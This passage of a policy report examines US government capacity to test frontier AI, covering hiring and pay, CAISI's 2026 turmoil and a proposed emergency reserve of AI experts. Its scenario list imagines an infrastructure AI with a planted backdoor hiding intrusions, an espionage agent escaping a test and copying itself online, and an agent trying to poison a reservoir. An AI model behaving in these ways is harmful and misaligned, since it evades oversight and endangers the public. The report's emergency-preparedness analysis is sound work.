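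Agencies can shorten the wait by granting interim access while the investigation continues, but the investigation may then never be finished. Homeland Security News Wire cites a report that one of Trump's close aides worked in the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process.

### What the faster routes remove

Each of the main routes around this process lets agencies skip a different part of it. Several of the details below come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's programme and wants Congress to loosen the hiring rules.

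- Direct-hire authority removes the ranking of applicants and veterans' preference. An agency can use it where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, and OPM has approved it for technical AI jobs until 2028. The agency must still advertise the job, and the vetting and pay limits stay the same.
- The excepted service removes the standard competition, so an agency can approach a particular person. Veterans' preference usually still applies.
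- Special pay authorities relax the limits on salary. An agency can add a bonus of up to 25 percent, or 50 percent with OPM's approval, but total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600. OPM can lift that limit for a few jobs through "critical position pay". The Pentagon also has a scheme for a limited number of highly qualified experts, whom it can hire outside the normal rules and pay more than usual.
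- An assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act removes the need to recruit the person at all. The agency borrows someone from a university, a non-profit organisation or a federally funded research centre, which can share the cost. The act does not cover companies, where most frontier expertise is. The Pentagon has a separate exchange programme for company staff.

Direct hire is the most obvious choice for a testing team, but it may save less time than its name suggests. Ranking and listing applicants take 16 days in OPM's timetable, so an agency that skipped both steps would still need 64 days. It would also face the long wait after the offer.

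Many managers do not use these routes because they do not know about them. In the 2024 budget year, 26 percent of hiring managers did not know which flexible hiring methods were available to them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. About 33 percent of federal advertisements for AI jobs used a faster route, compared with 17 percent for other technical jobs, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings.

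### The pay gap

Faster hiring does not attract candidates who find the salary too low, and Mahmood considers attracting good candidates a bigger problem than selecting them. The General Schedule, the ordinary federal pay scale, was capped at $195,200 in 2025. A few senior posts, most of which need Senate approval, paid up to $250,600. Mahmood compares these limits with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies.

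An engineer earning $500,000 who moved to the top of the General Schedule would take a pay cut of about 61 percent. At the $250,600 limit, the cut would still be about half. The $500,000 figure is only a rough estimate because it comes from Levels.fyi, which collects pay reports from employees. It also covers software engineers in general, so senior researchers may earn far more. Mahmood also mentions packages of up to $1.5 billion at Meta, but these are extreme cases and a poor guide to what a typical model tester would give up.

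People already in government may be more concerned about promotion than pay, as Brookings's interviewees were. Brookings found that 60 percent of the technical jobs whose pay scale it could identify were at grade 12 or above, where salaries start at around $100,000, which is good pay by federal standards. A higher pay ceiling would not solve the shortage of senior technical posts, which forces engineers who want to advance to compete hard for one, move sideways to another agency or leave the government.

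The Partnership for Public Service blames the difficulty of hiring and paying technical experts on a pay and grading system that dates from the 1940s and was meant for clerical work. It wants Congress to let agencies set pay according to occupation and the market.

### How UK AISI tops up civil service pay

UK AISI has found a way to do something similar inside an ordinary ministry. It pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which arrives with their normal pay and which they can spend as they like, as the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, its careers page, explains. The AI Security Institute gave these bands in its 2026 advertisement for the misuse red team:

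| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, and only the allowance differs. The institute can therefore pay an exceptional scientist more without raising the base.

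The allowance also costs the government less than the same amount of base salary, because the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base. At level 7 the contribution is about £21,600 a year, but it would be about £42,000 if the whole £145,000 were base salary. In an older AI Security Institute advertisement, level 4 staff had a base of £42,495 and the same total of £85,000 to £95,000. Since then, £4,860 has moved from the allowance to the base, so these staff get about £1,400 a year more in pension contributions for the same total salary.

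At $1.30 to the pound, the top band is worth about $188,500, slightly less than the American General Schedule ceiling, but UK AISI has a technical staff of more than 100. The pay ceiling therefore cannot be the only reason the American centre is so much smaller. The centre's budget of about $10 million is a more obvious reason. The comparison is a little unfair to the Americans, since AI jobs generally pay less in London than in San Francisco, so British recruits may be giving up less.

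### Why people accept less

UK AISI advertises benefits to recruits that a company cannot easily match. Staff get access to unreleased models from more than one developer, a direct line to the prime minister's office and the chance to influence how governments and companies handle AI. They can publish their work, and they can pursue risky research without having to turn it into a product. The institute also says its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

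Those people's decision to join is the best evidence that the offer works for some, but their reasons are harder to establish. The institute's careers page quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly its chief scientist, who found it "extremely motivating" to work alongside policy experts and civil servants. But recruiters choose testimonials from people who liked the job. The institute could learn more by asking the candidates who turned down its offers.

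A 2025 Deloitte survey of more than 23,000 Gen Z and millennial respondents found that pay, work-life balance and job market conditions were their main reasons for leaving a job, according to FedScoop's *Two-year Tech Force stints are aimed at young people’s approach to work*. Stability was among their top three career goals. This suggests that, for most people, a sense of mission will not make up for poor pay or an insecure job, though AI researchers may differ from the average respondent.

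### Tech Force

Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, is the largest current attempt to bring technologists into the US government. It aimed for a first group of 1,000 people, who would work in agencies for up to two years, mostly in teams of 30 to 40. OPM runs the recruitment centrally, agencies pay the salaries, and managers from the private sector lead the teams. Mahmood reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month.

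Turning that interest into staff took much longer. OPM started offering candidates to agencies around April 2026, and the first recruit started work in early May, according to WTOP News' *OPM chief touts hiring push after 300,000 worker departures last year* (2026). In May the programme had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started, rising to about 60 by June. On 17 November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, put the number at about 500, half the original goal, as reported in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). He said the programme was going "really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

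Two officials have publicly described obstacles to hiring. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that bringing a candidate on board takes a long time even after Tech Force has found them. Pete Waterman, who runs the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post, which may discourage other officials from describing problems.

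The gap between 200 people hired and 10 at work supports Zimmer's point. It also fits the government-wide averages, where most of the excess delay comes after the candidate accepts. Central recruitment can find good people quickly, but each agency still has to vet and onboard them.

OPM wants to expand the model. Kupor has announced more recruitment drives for particular departments, similar to the one for NASA. In guidance issued on 30 July 2026, OPM told agencies to include technology hiring in their plans for 2027 and encouraged them to use Tech Force, according to MeriTalk. It also set a target for early-career workers to make up at least 33 percent of all recruits from outside government. Mahmood suggests that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of each Tech Force salary. For 1,000 people, that implies an average salary of about $150,000.

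Tech Force recruits mainly engineers near the start of their careers, and some former federal technologists have questioned whether these recruits have enough experience. They could be very useful to a testing team for building simulated networks or maintaining software, but they are much less likely to know how to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model or argue with a developer's chief scientist about a disputed result. A government that needs senior evaluators has to recruit them separately, even if Tech Force reaches 1,000 recruits.

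### How many AI specialists the US government has sought

A Brookings study provides the best picture of federal demand for AI skills. It started with more than 165,000 job advertisements posted between January 2016 and 10 March 2026 in seven occupations, including computer science, statistics and data science. The researcher then removed non-technical jobs and routine IT work, using keywords that a language model proposed and she revised. She also interviewed 11 current and former employees of eight agencies.

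Just over 1,600 of the roughly 56,000 remaining technical advertisements, or just under 3 percent, explicitly mentioned AI. The share rose from zero in 2016 to around 8 percent in 2024. The number of AI advertisements rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, and then fell. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, the government posted only 160 advertisements for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

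These figures measure demand, not hires, since one advertisement can fill several posts or none. They leave out agencies that recruit through other channels and AI jobs with vague descriptions. The study is mainly about agencies that want to use AI, so a hospital data scientist counts as much as a frontier model tester.

Much of the rise came from a recruitment drive under President Biden. His executive order of 30 October 2023 told agencies to hire people who could build and test AI models, manage AI projects or deal with the legal consequences. The task force in charge gave early figures of around 250 expected recruits by summer 2024 and another 500 planned between September 2024 and September 2025, but these do not show how many people actually joined. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

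The job cuts of 2025 then hit a workforce with many newcomers. New federal employees are easier to dismiss during their probationary period, which lasts up to three years in some agencies. At least a quarter of the AI job advertisements in the Brookings data date from 2024 or later, so many recent AI recruits were probably still on probation when the cuts began. Brookings could not establish how many of them lost their jobs. Nearly every member of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team, resigned in April 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service.

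More than 300,000 people left the federal government in 2025, and it is now trying to recruit again. Job announcements rose by 23 percent between February and March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *A year after DOGE, Trump administration is quietly hiring again*. Jacqueline Simon, policy director of the largest federal employees' union, pointed out that people who return have to start again on probation. This gives engineers who were dismissed through no fault of their own a good reason to hesitate before returning.

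### Short tours and lost knowledge

Kupor defends two-year terms by arguing that young people plan their careers in short stages and can stay on if they like the work. At a congressional hearing, the Democrat Steny Hoyer told him that the government had badly undermined stability, and Kupor replied that young people care more about learning and advancing in their careers. Two years may well suit someone who wants to serve without giving up a career in industry, but such short terms create difficulties for the team.

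A team of 20 testers who each serve two years would lose about ten people a year. If the agency started replacing each tester only after they left, and took 101 days to fill the post, about 12 percent of the posts would be empty at any time. The replacements would also need time to become useful. A recruit whose Top Secret investigation began on the first day and took 206 days would spend more than a quarter of their two years without access to classified work.

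Testers also take knowledge with them when they leave. A successor can read the code for a simulated network attack, but may not know which server tends to crash or why the team stopped trusting last year's scores. Brookings therefore recommends that agencies pair short-term recruits with permanent technologists, who know how the agency works and keep its knowledge and relationships when the recruits leave. It also recommends better career ladders for permanent staff, since retention bonuses keep people only for a time. Even senior staff can be removed, as CAISI's director was in April 2026.

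### Shares, former employers and future jobs

A testing team benefits from people who have trained frontier models, but most of those people have worked for the companies whose models the team tests, and they may still own shares in a former employer. If an evaluator with shares in one developer finds that a rival's model can carry out a serious cyberattack, a harsh report could damage the rival and raise the value of the evaluator's shares. The rival can then easily cast doubt on the finding, even if it is correct.

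An evaluator may go easy on a company that might hire them next year, and a list of their shareholdings would not reveal this conflict. Tech Force makes a return to industry part of its offer, and Kupor has said that OPM wants to help people who choose to go back. Brookings argues that the government must address both real and perceived conflicts of interest among short-term recruits.

Selling the shares (divestment) removes the financial interest completely. It is also the most expensive remedy for the recruit, who gives up any later rise in value and may struggle to sell shares in a private company at a fair price. Mahmood lists divestment among the reasons AI experts hesitate to join the government.

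Recusal costs the recruit less than selling shares, because the evaluator keeps them but stays out of any work that could affect their value. Recusal is the default under US ethics rules, although an agency can require a sale if recusal would keep someone from doing the central part of the job. That could easily happen in a testing team. There are only a few frontier developers, and results for one can affect the share prices of the others, so an evaluator who avoided every conflict might have very little left to test.

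A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain jobs for some time after they leave. It weakens the incentive to please a future employer, but it can be very costly for someone on a short tour. An engineer who leaves a job paying $500,000 a year to work for two years at the General Schedule pay ceiling forgoes about $610,000. A one-year ban on working for any AI company could cost the engineer up to another $500,000 if they found no other paid work.

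Governments can make conflict-of-interest rules less burdensome by fitting them to each job. The person who signs off test results could be required to sell all shares in AI companies, while an engineer who maintains the testing software could only have to declare theirs. A cooling-off period could cover only the companies whose models the official had tested in the previous year. The government could also pay officials during this period, which would cost about $98,000 for six months at the General Schedule ceiling, before pension and other employment costs.

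## How technical findings reach decisions

An evaluator with no shares in any AI company can still produce a finding that nobody acts on. Suppose CAISI found that an unreleased model completed the simulated 32-step network attack in most of its runs. The testers have the power only to tell the developer, who might delay the release or strengthen the safeguards, and to brief their superiors in the Commerce Department.

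### From a test result to an action

Several bodies hold the powers to act. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of a technology. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to fix their systems, but it can only offer a private hospital advice and tools. The president can direct both, and Congress can create new powers. A finding can therefore reach an official who cannot use it. Someone at CISA who learned about the network attack could protect the government's own computers but could not keep the model off the market.

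Officials can also ignore the finding. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the American centre, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. An official may have a good reason to set a finding aside, such as that a freely downloadable model can already do the same thing. But without a duty to respond, the official does not have to give that reason or even record receiving the finding.

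A published finding can have an effect without going through officials. A bank that reads about the result can repair its network sooner, other researchers can look for mistakes in the test, and a member of Congress can ask why nobody acted. Publication can also help attackers. A team can reduce this risk by publishing the result and a general description of the test, but withholding the steps of the attack until the developer has fixed the problem.

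How far a team's findings get depends largely on four things:

- Expertise is the ability to run a sound test and understand the result.
- Access means being able to test the model that matters, preferably before its release.
- Authority is the legal power to act on a finding, or to make somebody else respond to it.
- Independence means that people with an interest in the finding cannot change it, suppress it or punish the person who reports it.

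A team can have some of these and lack the others. In 2026, the American centre had expertise and access but had little effect on the government's largest decisions about AI.

### What happened to the American centre in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI (now CAISSI) in April, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If the administration was worried about a conflict of interest, having Burns recuse himself from decisions about Anthropic would have been a milder remedy. Chris Fall, who had held posts at the Energy Department and the White House science office, replaced him.

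In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. The testing continued, according to two people who spoke to Transformer.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary 30-day preview of powerful models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. They must set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", to which the preview applies. The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead agencies only have to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of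 NIST, and even this was added late in drafting, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

The order also rules out using its preview scheme to create a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out several weaknesses: developers can decline to take part, the criteria for a covered model may be too narrow, and the order provides no new money. The order also does not specify clearly which organisation should build the tests.

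A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to two senior White House officials (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported a large role for the NSA, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the centre publish as much as possible.

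The administration also used a much stronger power than anything in the June order. It imposed export controls, which normally limit what a company may supply to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to suspend access. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes the real process as a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

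CAISI played a small part in this. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. He later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI played a similarly small part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

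This account relies heavily on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot easily tell what persuaded a cabinet secretary. Bessent may have relied on the centre's results without saying so. If the administration had stated in advance which test results would lead to controls and which would end them, outsiders could have judged this much more easily, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting director while continuing to run NIST, SC Media reported in *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

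In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent director and was still not publishing its research. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), cites two anonymous former officials who said the centre's officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so nobody outside knows whether the office can change findings or is only told about them.

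### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times lists the other members, citing media reports of the force's charter. The three vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, whose agency runs Tech Force. Vice President JD Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

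Under the reported charter, the force must examine risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. It must also consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Such a requirement would give assessment teams information they now get only if a company volunteers it.

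The force has 120 days to report to Trump and Wiles on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of overregulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts.

The most concrete follow-up so far is the Justice Department's own task force. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it was announced on 5 November and will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force may help prosecutors avoid duplicating work, but it does not affect how the government tests models.

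The force brings together people who can get a decision made, which CAISI could not do in the summer. However, it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can recommend rules but cannot impose them. Clayton has said he expects ways of governing AI to develop through dialogue, and he cited the risk management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. But both agencies can punish firms that break their rules, which makes firms more willing to talk.

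The force also needs technical advice. None of the members named so far comes from CAISSI, although its staff could brief the force. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). If most of the technical evidence came from the AI companies, the force would have little way of checking it.

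### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to prepare for AGI specifically. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The deputy defence secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most other members are the deputy heads of the armed services and senior Pentagon officials.

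The committee has to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and controlling AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether rival states are pursuing it and develop defences against their use of it. It must also plan how commanders will be able to override AI systems.

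The act does not define AGI, so the committee will have to choose a definition, and its choice could decide whether it sees AGI as urgent or distant. The act also does not require the committee to consult CAISSI or include any independent AI researchers. The committee's members have the rank to change budgets and military doctrine, but they will depend on their staff to judge whether a forecast is any good.

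The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, but it is unclear whether it met the deadline. In early March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth to stress the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal basis expires at the end of 2027, so Congress will have to renew it if progress towards AGI takes longer than that.

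### Does the British institute have more influence?

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but its staff are much closer to the people who run the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Transformer concludes that UK AISI appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart, and mentions its work with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

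The table compares what the main bodies have.

| Body | Expertise | Access to models | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Strong, but a small staff | Depends on developers' goodwill | None over companies or other agencies | Weak: the White House has removed a director and stopped publication |
| UK AISI | Strong, with a larger staff | Depends on developers' goodwill | No regulatory powers | Part of a ministry, with close ties to the prime minister |
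| NSA, under the June order | Strong on cyberattacks | Voluntary 30-day preview | Decides which models the preview covers | Part of the Pentagon, with classified results |
| Super Intelligence Force | Depends on agencies and outside advice | None reported | Can only recommend | Reports to the president |

The best test of influence is whether a finding changed a decision. The clearest evidence of UK AISI's influence concerns companies' decisions. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and neither lists any from CAISI. A developer that learns about a vulnerability before release can fix it, which may well prevent more harm than briefing a minister.

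Even this evidence is limited, because developers write these documents and choose whom to credit. CAISI may have reported flaws privately or in classified form, especially after the administration told it to stop publishing. UK AISI also has several times CAISI's staff and money, so its size may explain the difference better than its place in government does.

There is much less evidence about British government decisions. Transformer does not name a decision that a minister changed because of a UK AISI finding. Leung's second job shows that the institute can reach the prime minister, but not that the prime minister acts on its advice. Private advice is hard to trace, so the lack of public examples does not show that the institute has had no effect. The claim that it has more influence is plausible for companies but unproven for the government.

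Britain has also not had to make a public decision as difficult as the one on Mythos. An institute may find it easier to stay on good terms with ministers when its findings do not threaten to take a leading domestic company's main product off the market.

### Closeness to the leader or independence

The Mythos episode is a good argument for giving CAISI closer ties to the White House. The people who decided had direct access to the president, while CAISI's findings normally had to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department. Each manager along the way can shorten a finding, delay it or leave it out. The Associated Press also reported the view that closer ties could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

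Critics of the new reporting line fear that officials could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Burns's removal makes this fear more credible, because the next director knows that the White House can remove a director within days. That director may soften an unwelcome result even without a direct order. People outside government could not detect this if the centre published nothing.

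A government can avoid some of this conflict by giving the leader early access to findings but no power to change them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which the Associated Press uses as a comparison, is part of a cabinet department but still publishes its crash-test results. An AI centre could brief the White House immediately and publish a summary of its findings after a fixed period, such as 60 days, even if they were unwelcome. It could send the classified details to the relevant congressional committees on the day it publishes the summary. Its director could serve a fixed term.

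These protections would make it harder to hide that officials had ignored the centre's advice, though they would not make anyone follow it. An informal reporting line provides none of these protections, so the present American arrangement has the main risk of closeness and, so far, little visible benefit.

### Standards body, security agency or regulator

Companies show their models to a standards body such as NIST partly because it cannot punish them, and Budd described its experts as a trusted resource for the industry. NIST can also publish tests that universities and smaller companies can use, but it has no say over what happens after the tests. Some members of Congress also worry that the Commerce Department's main task, promoting economic growth, could conflict with warning about a profitable product. They have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense departments.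 The Energy Department already has national security laboratories and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing.

A security agency can compare a model's abilities with classified information about real attacks, and national security officials are used to acting on its warnings. Breaking Defense (2026) described the NSA's role in the June order as central. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so a process run by the NSA might miss a model that is mediocre at hacking and very good at designing toxins. Classification also prevents most of the hospitals and local utilities that need to protect themselves from seeing the results. The Congressional Research Service adds that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems a target.

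Unlike the other two, a regulator can require a company to submit a model, answer questions or delay a release. The main arguments against having one are that a slow regulator could hold back useful products, and that companies may share less with testers who can penalise them.

Some designs have more limited powers. A draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee private auditors, and frontier developers would have to hire one. This would guarantee that somebody outside the company examined the model, but as drafted, the company would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations and could still release the model after a bad audit.

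Another bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI. The board would identify causes and recommend improvements, but it could not regulate, and its findings would not create legal liability, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Companies might therefore speak to it more openly, but it would start work only after an incident had caused damage.

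A sensible division of work among agencies would leave open research and general testing with a technical centre, give the NSA the tests that depend on secret information, and give the power to restrict a model to an official who has to explain the decision. The June order makes such cooperation possible but does not guarantee the technical centre a role.

### A law or the president's discretion

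The American centre's duties are not yet set in statute, so a president can change most of them without Congress. This flexibility let Biden's administration open the centre quickly and Trump's shift its focus from safety to security. It also avoids the risk that a detailed statute will go out of date in a field where the important tests change every few months. Obernolte's bill, for example, limits the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. He proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right number.

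The case for establishing the centre in law is that skilled people hesitate to join an office that the next administration may abolish, and companies hesitate to rely on it. A law could also require publication and regular reports to Congress, which a president's order cannot guarantee for long. But a law would not have saved Burns's job or given his successor a say on Mythos unless it also protected the director and obliged officials to respond to findings.

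Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved in June, would do less than that. It would put the centre into law under a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise its funding through 2032. It also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers. According to Transformer, the authorised sum is low partly because a House rule stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

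The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The Great American AI Act never got beyond a discussion draft, and most Democrats objected that it would override too many state AI laws. One possible vehicle is the annual defence bill, which LawAI, a research institute, considers one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. But the 2027 provisions that LawAI highlights concern autonomous weapons, AI purchases and rival states' abilities. The Senate had not begun debating its version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

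*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, and may go ahead without him. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents, leave stricter state laws in force and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

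A new majority makes a stronger law more likely, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Supporters of a stronger centre will still need Republicans such as Obernolte and Budd, who may be more willing to accept a permanent centre that publishes its findings than one that can block a model.

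## Bringing in outside experts during an emergency

Even a well-funded testing centre would have too few people for a large AI emergency. CAISI had just over 20 staff in late 2025. If a hostile state seemed to have tampered with the AI systems that protect the power grid, the government would need surge capacity, the ability to bring in specialists from companies, universities and research groups within days.

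*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a national reserve of AI experts for emergencies. They also support hiring more permanent staff, but argue that the government could never afford to keep hundreds of specialists at company salaries. They add that people who work on frontier models every day know the newest systems best, and that each crisis will need a different mix of skills.

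### Seven imagined emergencies

O'Brien and colleagues describe seven crises that they consider plausible within two to five years:

- A public model pieces together secret details of US spy satellites from unclassified sources.
- A military warning system raises false alarms and skips the human check on them.
- A hostile state activates a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure.
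- An American AI agent built for espionage escapes during a test and copies itself across the internet.
- Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model that is good at designing biological agents.
- An attacker gets around a model's safeguards and uses it to make a new pathogen.
- A drug company's AI agent designs a toxic chemical and tries to have it put in a reservoir.

In the infrastructure scenario, regional grid operators use an AI model to watch for cyberattacks. A week after a hostile state invades a US ally, power flows begin to fluctuate. The model reports no problems, but it has stopped flagging a type of intrusion it used to catch. If the operators keep the model running, it may hide an attack, but if they switch it off, they return to separate older systems and lose their shared view of the grid. The outside experts would study the logs, look for the signal that activates the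 backdoor, check other infrastructure for the same problem and design a manual override.

The researchers collected ideas from AI security practitioners and had experts review the scenarios several times. They kept only crises in which AI specialists organised by the government could help substantially, and they assigned no probabilities. The list therefore illustrates what such specialists might do, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a real emergency would need them.

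### Who has the skills

O'Brien and colleagues divide the expertise into eight classes. Teams at the frontier companies often cover all of them, so the last column gives only examples.

| Expertise | Use in a crisis | Where such people work |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out why a model misbehaves and regain control | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research |
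| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Find out what a model can do and how it fails | METR, CAISI |
| Multi-agent safety | Stop AI agents from colluding or setting each other off | Frontier companies |
| Engineering and hardware | Track computing use, restore an older version, shut a system down | AI and cloud companies, some federal agencies |
| Adversarial defence | Protect weights, remove backdoors | Frontier companies, university laboratories |
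| Application security | Block attempts to get around safeguards | Mostly private companies |
| Data integrity and forensics | Find contaminated data and trace its origin | Frontier companies |
| Systems safety and governance | Check a model's controls against standards | Frontier companies, NIST |

Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND are probably the easiest places to recruit from quickly, because they already have government contracts and many staff with security clearance. But they cannot supply enough people by themselves. Doctoral students rarely own shares in AI companies, but they are scattered across many universities and have little experience of emergencies. People who know both AI and a field such as biology are scarce everywhere, and specialists in the two fields cannot develop a common language during a crisis.

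This account draws on public documents and interviews with current and former officials and outside experts. Interviews are good for finding obstacles that don't appear in the written rules. For example, one expert said that some agencies grant interim clearances with so many restrictions that the holder can do little useful work. Several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less willing to serve if the Department of Homeland Security ran the scheme.

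The study relied on interviews with people who agreed to talk, so it cannot show how many experts exist or how many would respond to an emergency call-up. The government has no complete list of its own cleared AI security staff, and companies are reluctant to describe theirs. The study also covers only US citizens, because classified work usually requires citizenship. A small trial call-up would give much better evidence of how many would respond.

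### How a reserve would work

The faster federal hiring routes still typically take three to six months. One emergency route allows an agency to fill a "critical hiring need" for 30 days, with one 30-day extension. O'Brien and colleagues think this route might bring someone in within days or a couple of weeks, but the security clearance would still take months.

With a reserve, the government does most of this work before the emergency. The table's figures for an ordinary hire come from the Federation of American Scientists (55 days to an accepted offer) and GAO (206 days for a Top Secret clearance). Its figures for a reserve, counted in days after the alarm, are untested estimates of what a well-prepared reserve could aim for.

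| Step | Before the emergency | Reserve, after the alarm | Ordinary hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the experts | Recruit by skill and update the list | 1 day to choose names | 55 days |
| Agree terms with employers | Two weeks or more for a new partner | 1 day to confirm release | None, as the recruit leaves the employer |
| Vet them | About 206 days | 0 | 206 days |
| Rehearse | Two exercises a year | 0 | None |
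| Call them up | Issue passes, computers and accounts | 1 day | A few weeks, during vetting |
| Protect them legally | Settle pay, job protection and ethics rules | 1 day to check for conflicts | Part of hiring |
| Start work | | After about 4 days | After about 261 days |
| Release them | Agree how service ends | Usually within 130 days of service a year | When the job ends |

The gap of more than eight months comes from the comparison most favourable to a reserve. According to one interviewee, the Pentagon has begun to issue interim clearances within days or weeks. If emergency hiring and an interim clearance each took two weeks, an expert with no earlier arrangement could start in about a month, and the reserve would save a little over three weeks. That could be decisive during an attack on the grid but would matter much less in an investigation that lasts several months.

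Agencies would first record which of their own staff have the right skills and clearances. A central office would then recruit a reserve of outside experts to fill the gaps. It would need to update its list of these experts often, since researchers change employers and their skills go out of date.

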